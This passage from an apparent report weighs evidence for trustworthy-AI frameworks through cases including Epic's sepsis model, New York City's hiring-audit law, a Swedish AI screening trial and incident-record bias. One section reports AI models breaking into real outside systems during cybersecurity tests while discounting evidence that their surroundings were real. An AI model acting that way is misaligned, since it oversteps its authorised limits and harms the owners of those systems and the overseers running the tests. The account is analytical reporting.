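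Timing may be part of the explanation. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders them, the patient's score rises, and the alert looks like a correct prediction even though it gives the doctor no new information. A developer who counts such alerts as successes will report a higher accuracy than a hospital gets in practice.

In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had redesigned the model. Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. These changes addressed the main criticisms, but neither the Michigan study nor STAT's account shows whether patients did better afterwards. That is also harder to determine now, because if each hospital trains its own version,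 a good result at one hospital is only limited evidence about the next.

This case supports NIST's recommendation of independent validation as a way to find faults. It also shows a weakness of documentation, because a model card containing Epic's original figures would have reported the company's own tests correctly and still misled a hospital about what to expect. A lender that buys a credit model should likewise test the model on its own past borrowers, using only the information it had when it made each loan.

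### New York City's hiring-audit law

Outsiders audited the face-analysis software and the sepsis model, and they chose what to test. New York City tried to make audits routine by law. Its Local Law 144, which the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

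In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits as a determined job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer, checking its website and two job sites. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

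The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, and others may have sent their notices by email. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. The study's title names this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many don't.

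When the researchers contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Another had decided not to use its tools for jobs in New York City. That decision changed how a deployed system was used, but it wasn't necessarily an improvement, because no law requires the employer to publish how fairly its human recruiters choose.

Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing a group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the minimum under the four-fifths test. Yet some auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

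Selective publication could produce this pattern by itself. Suppose employers audit 100 tools and half have a ratio below 0.8. If employers publish 40 of the 50 good results and two of the 50 bad ones, about 95% of the published audits will show a ratio of 0.8 or higher. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because the maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost far more. *Null Compliance* describes one employer that took down an audit containing two low ratios, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

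A longer search had the same difficulty. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every public audit they knew of up to early November 2024, 116 in all, and describe extensive problems finding them. Even a complete collection of published audits leaves out those that employers did not publish.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination. The city hoped that publicity would push employers towards fairer tools, as it may have done in the face-analysis case. In that case, Buolamwini and Gebru chose the companies and published every result, whereas a New York employer decides whether it needs an audit, pays the auditor and has a good chance of escaping notice if it never posts the report.

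That chance was high because enforcement was weak. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called the enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, and the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The auditors also made test calls about automated hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP.

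DCWP had received very few complaints, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). This is poor evidence that employers were complying, because calls were misrouted and most rejected candidates can't know whether a tool was involved or had enough influence for the law to cover it. DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools.

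WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division. The department's priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine wants to enforce existing laws against technology companies. These changes strengthen the department's capacity but don't yet show that candidates get fairer treatment.

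The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The study could provide evidence about the tools' effects, but it could show the audit law's effects only if the researchers could also compare outcomes with and without audits.

Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires written notices instead of audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, even unintentionally. The Illinois ban addresses discriminatory effects directly, but someone still has to measure them, and the ban gives employers another reason not to keep a record of them.

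Nobody can yet say whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination in hiring. Missing audits make it impossible to measure a trend, and the published ones are probably not typical. The law is a warning for any plan to make fairness testing compulsory while letting the organisations that must do the testing decide the scope and whether to publish the results.

### What a trial of one product can show

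Some individual AI products have much stronger outcome evidence. For example, Gommers and colleagues published a Swedish trial of AI in breast-cancer screening in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their X-ray images read either by radiologists with help from AI or by two radiologists without it.

The radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those who didn't, and did not cause more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant.

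For every 100 cancers in the group without AI, screening found about 74 and missed 26, which appeared between screenings. A 12% fall in missed cancers would reduce the 26 to about 23. Since screening found 80.5% of all cancers in the AI group, it must have found about 95. So the radiologists with AI found roughly 21 more cancers for every three fewer they missed. Earlier treatment probably helped some of the patients with these additional cancers, but some of the cancers may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

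The trial is strong evidence about this product in Swedish screening, but it provides almost no evidence about trustworthy-AI frameworks. Every woman in the AI group had her images read with the same system, so the trial can't show whether the developer's documentation, risk assessment or fairness tests made the system better. Adding more patients wouldn't change this, because the trial would still cover only one product.

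A product trial can also make some procedural evidence less important. Suppose the lender randomly assigned applications to be decided with or without its model, and in both groups approved a small random sample of those it would otherwise have refused. It could then estimate how many creditworthy people each method turned away. An applicant has more reason to care about that number than about whether the lender held a certificate.

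### The 2026 testing incidents

Formal safety procedures do not rule out serious failures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that Meta and Google had confirmed intrusions by their own models during tests.

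Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Such certificates typically last three years, so the company probably still held one when it disclosed these incidents. A certificate covers only the management system, so the failures don't prove that Anthropic didn't deserve its certificate. But they show that a company with a certified management system, specialist safety staff and a published safety policy can still connect a dangerous test to the internet by mistake.

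The procedures may still have helped. Nobody knows how many similar mistakes they prevented, or how often companies with weaker procedures make such mistakes. Anthropic also examined the incidents and published its findings, which a less careful company might not have done.

The lender could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If its engineers tested a letter-writing agent with invented applications but left it connected to the live email system, real customers could receive refusals for loans they never requested. A policy requiring separate test systems would help, but someone would still have to try sending a message out of the test system to confirm that it fails.

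### Why incident records can't compare users with non-users

Existing records of failures can't make up for the shortage of trials. Researchers would need to compare the number of incidents at organisations that use a framework with the number at organisations that don't, but an organisation's chance of appearing in the records depends on how closely anyone is looking at it.

Suppose framework users operate 100 systems and other organisations operate 400. Better-run organisations find and disclose more of their failures, so the public record might look like this.

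| | Framework users | Other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in use | 100 | 400 |
| Systems with a serious failure | 20 | 200 |
| Share of failures that become public | 50% | 10% |
| Incidents in the public record | 10 | 20 |
| Apparent failure rate | 10% | 5% |
| True failure rate | 20% | 50% |

The framework users appear to fail twice as often as the others, although their true failure rate is less than half as high. The error could also make framework users look better than they are if, as Mumtaz and colleagues warn, careful organisations fix their failures quietly while journalists and users expose everyone else's.

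Researchers usually don't know how many systems are in use, so they can count failures but can't calculate a failure rate. They would also need to know which framework each organisation was using when the failure occurred, and whether it applied the framework to that system. Otherwise, an organisation that adopted a framework after a scandal could be counted as having used it beforehand.

Incidents are also hard to count consistently, because one wrong refusal letter could be an incident, and so could a fault that affected 20,000 letters. Participants at NIST's May 2026 workshop discussed attacks on AI systems together with harms from misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. A framework might reduce one of these but not another, so a single total could hide its benefit.

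The workshop's findings, published in November, suggest that better data will not be available soon. NIST lists monitoring, evidence collection and the sharing of incident information among the areas for future work, and plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. Shared records would help most with failures that somebody notices, such as an intrusion or an obviously false letter, and much less with wrongful loan refusals, which usually go unnoticed.
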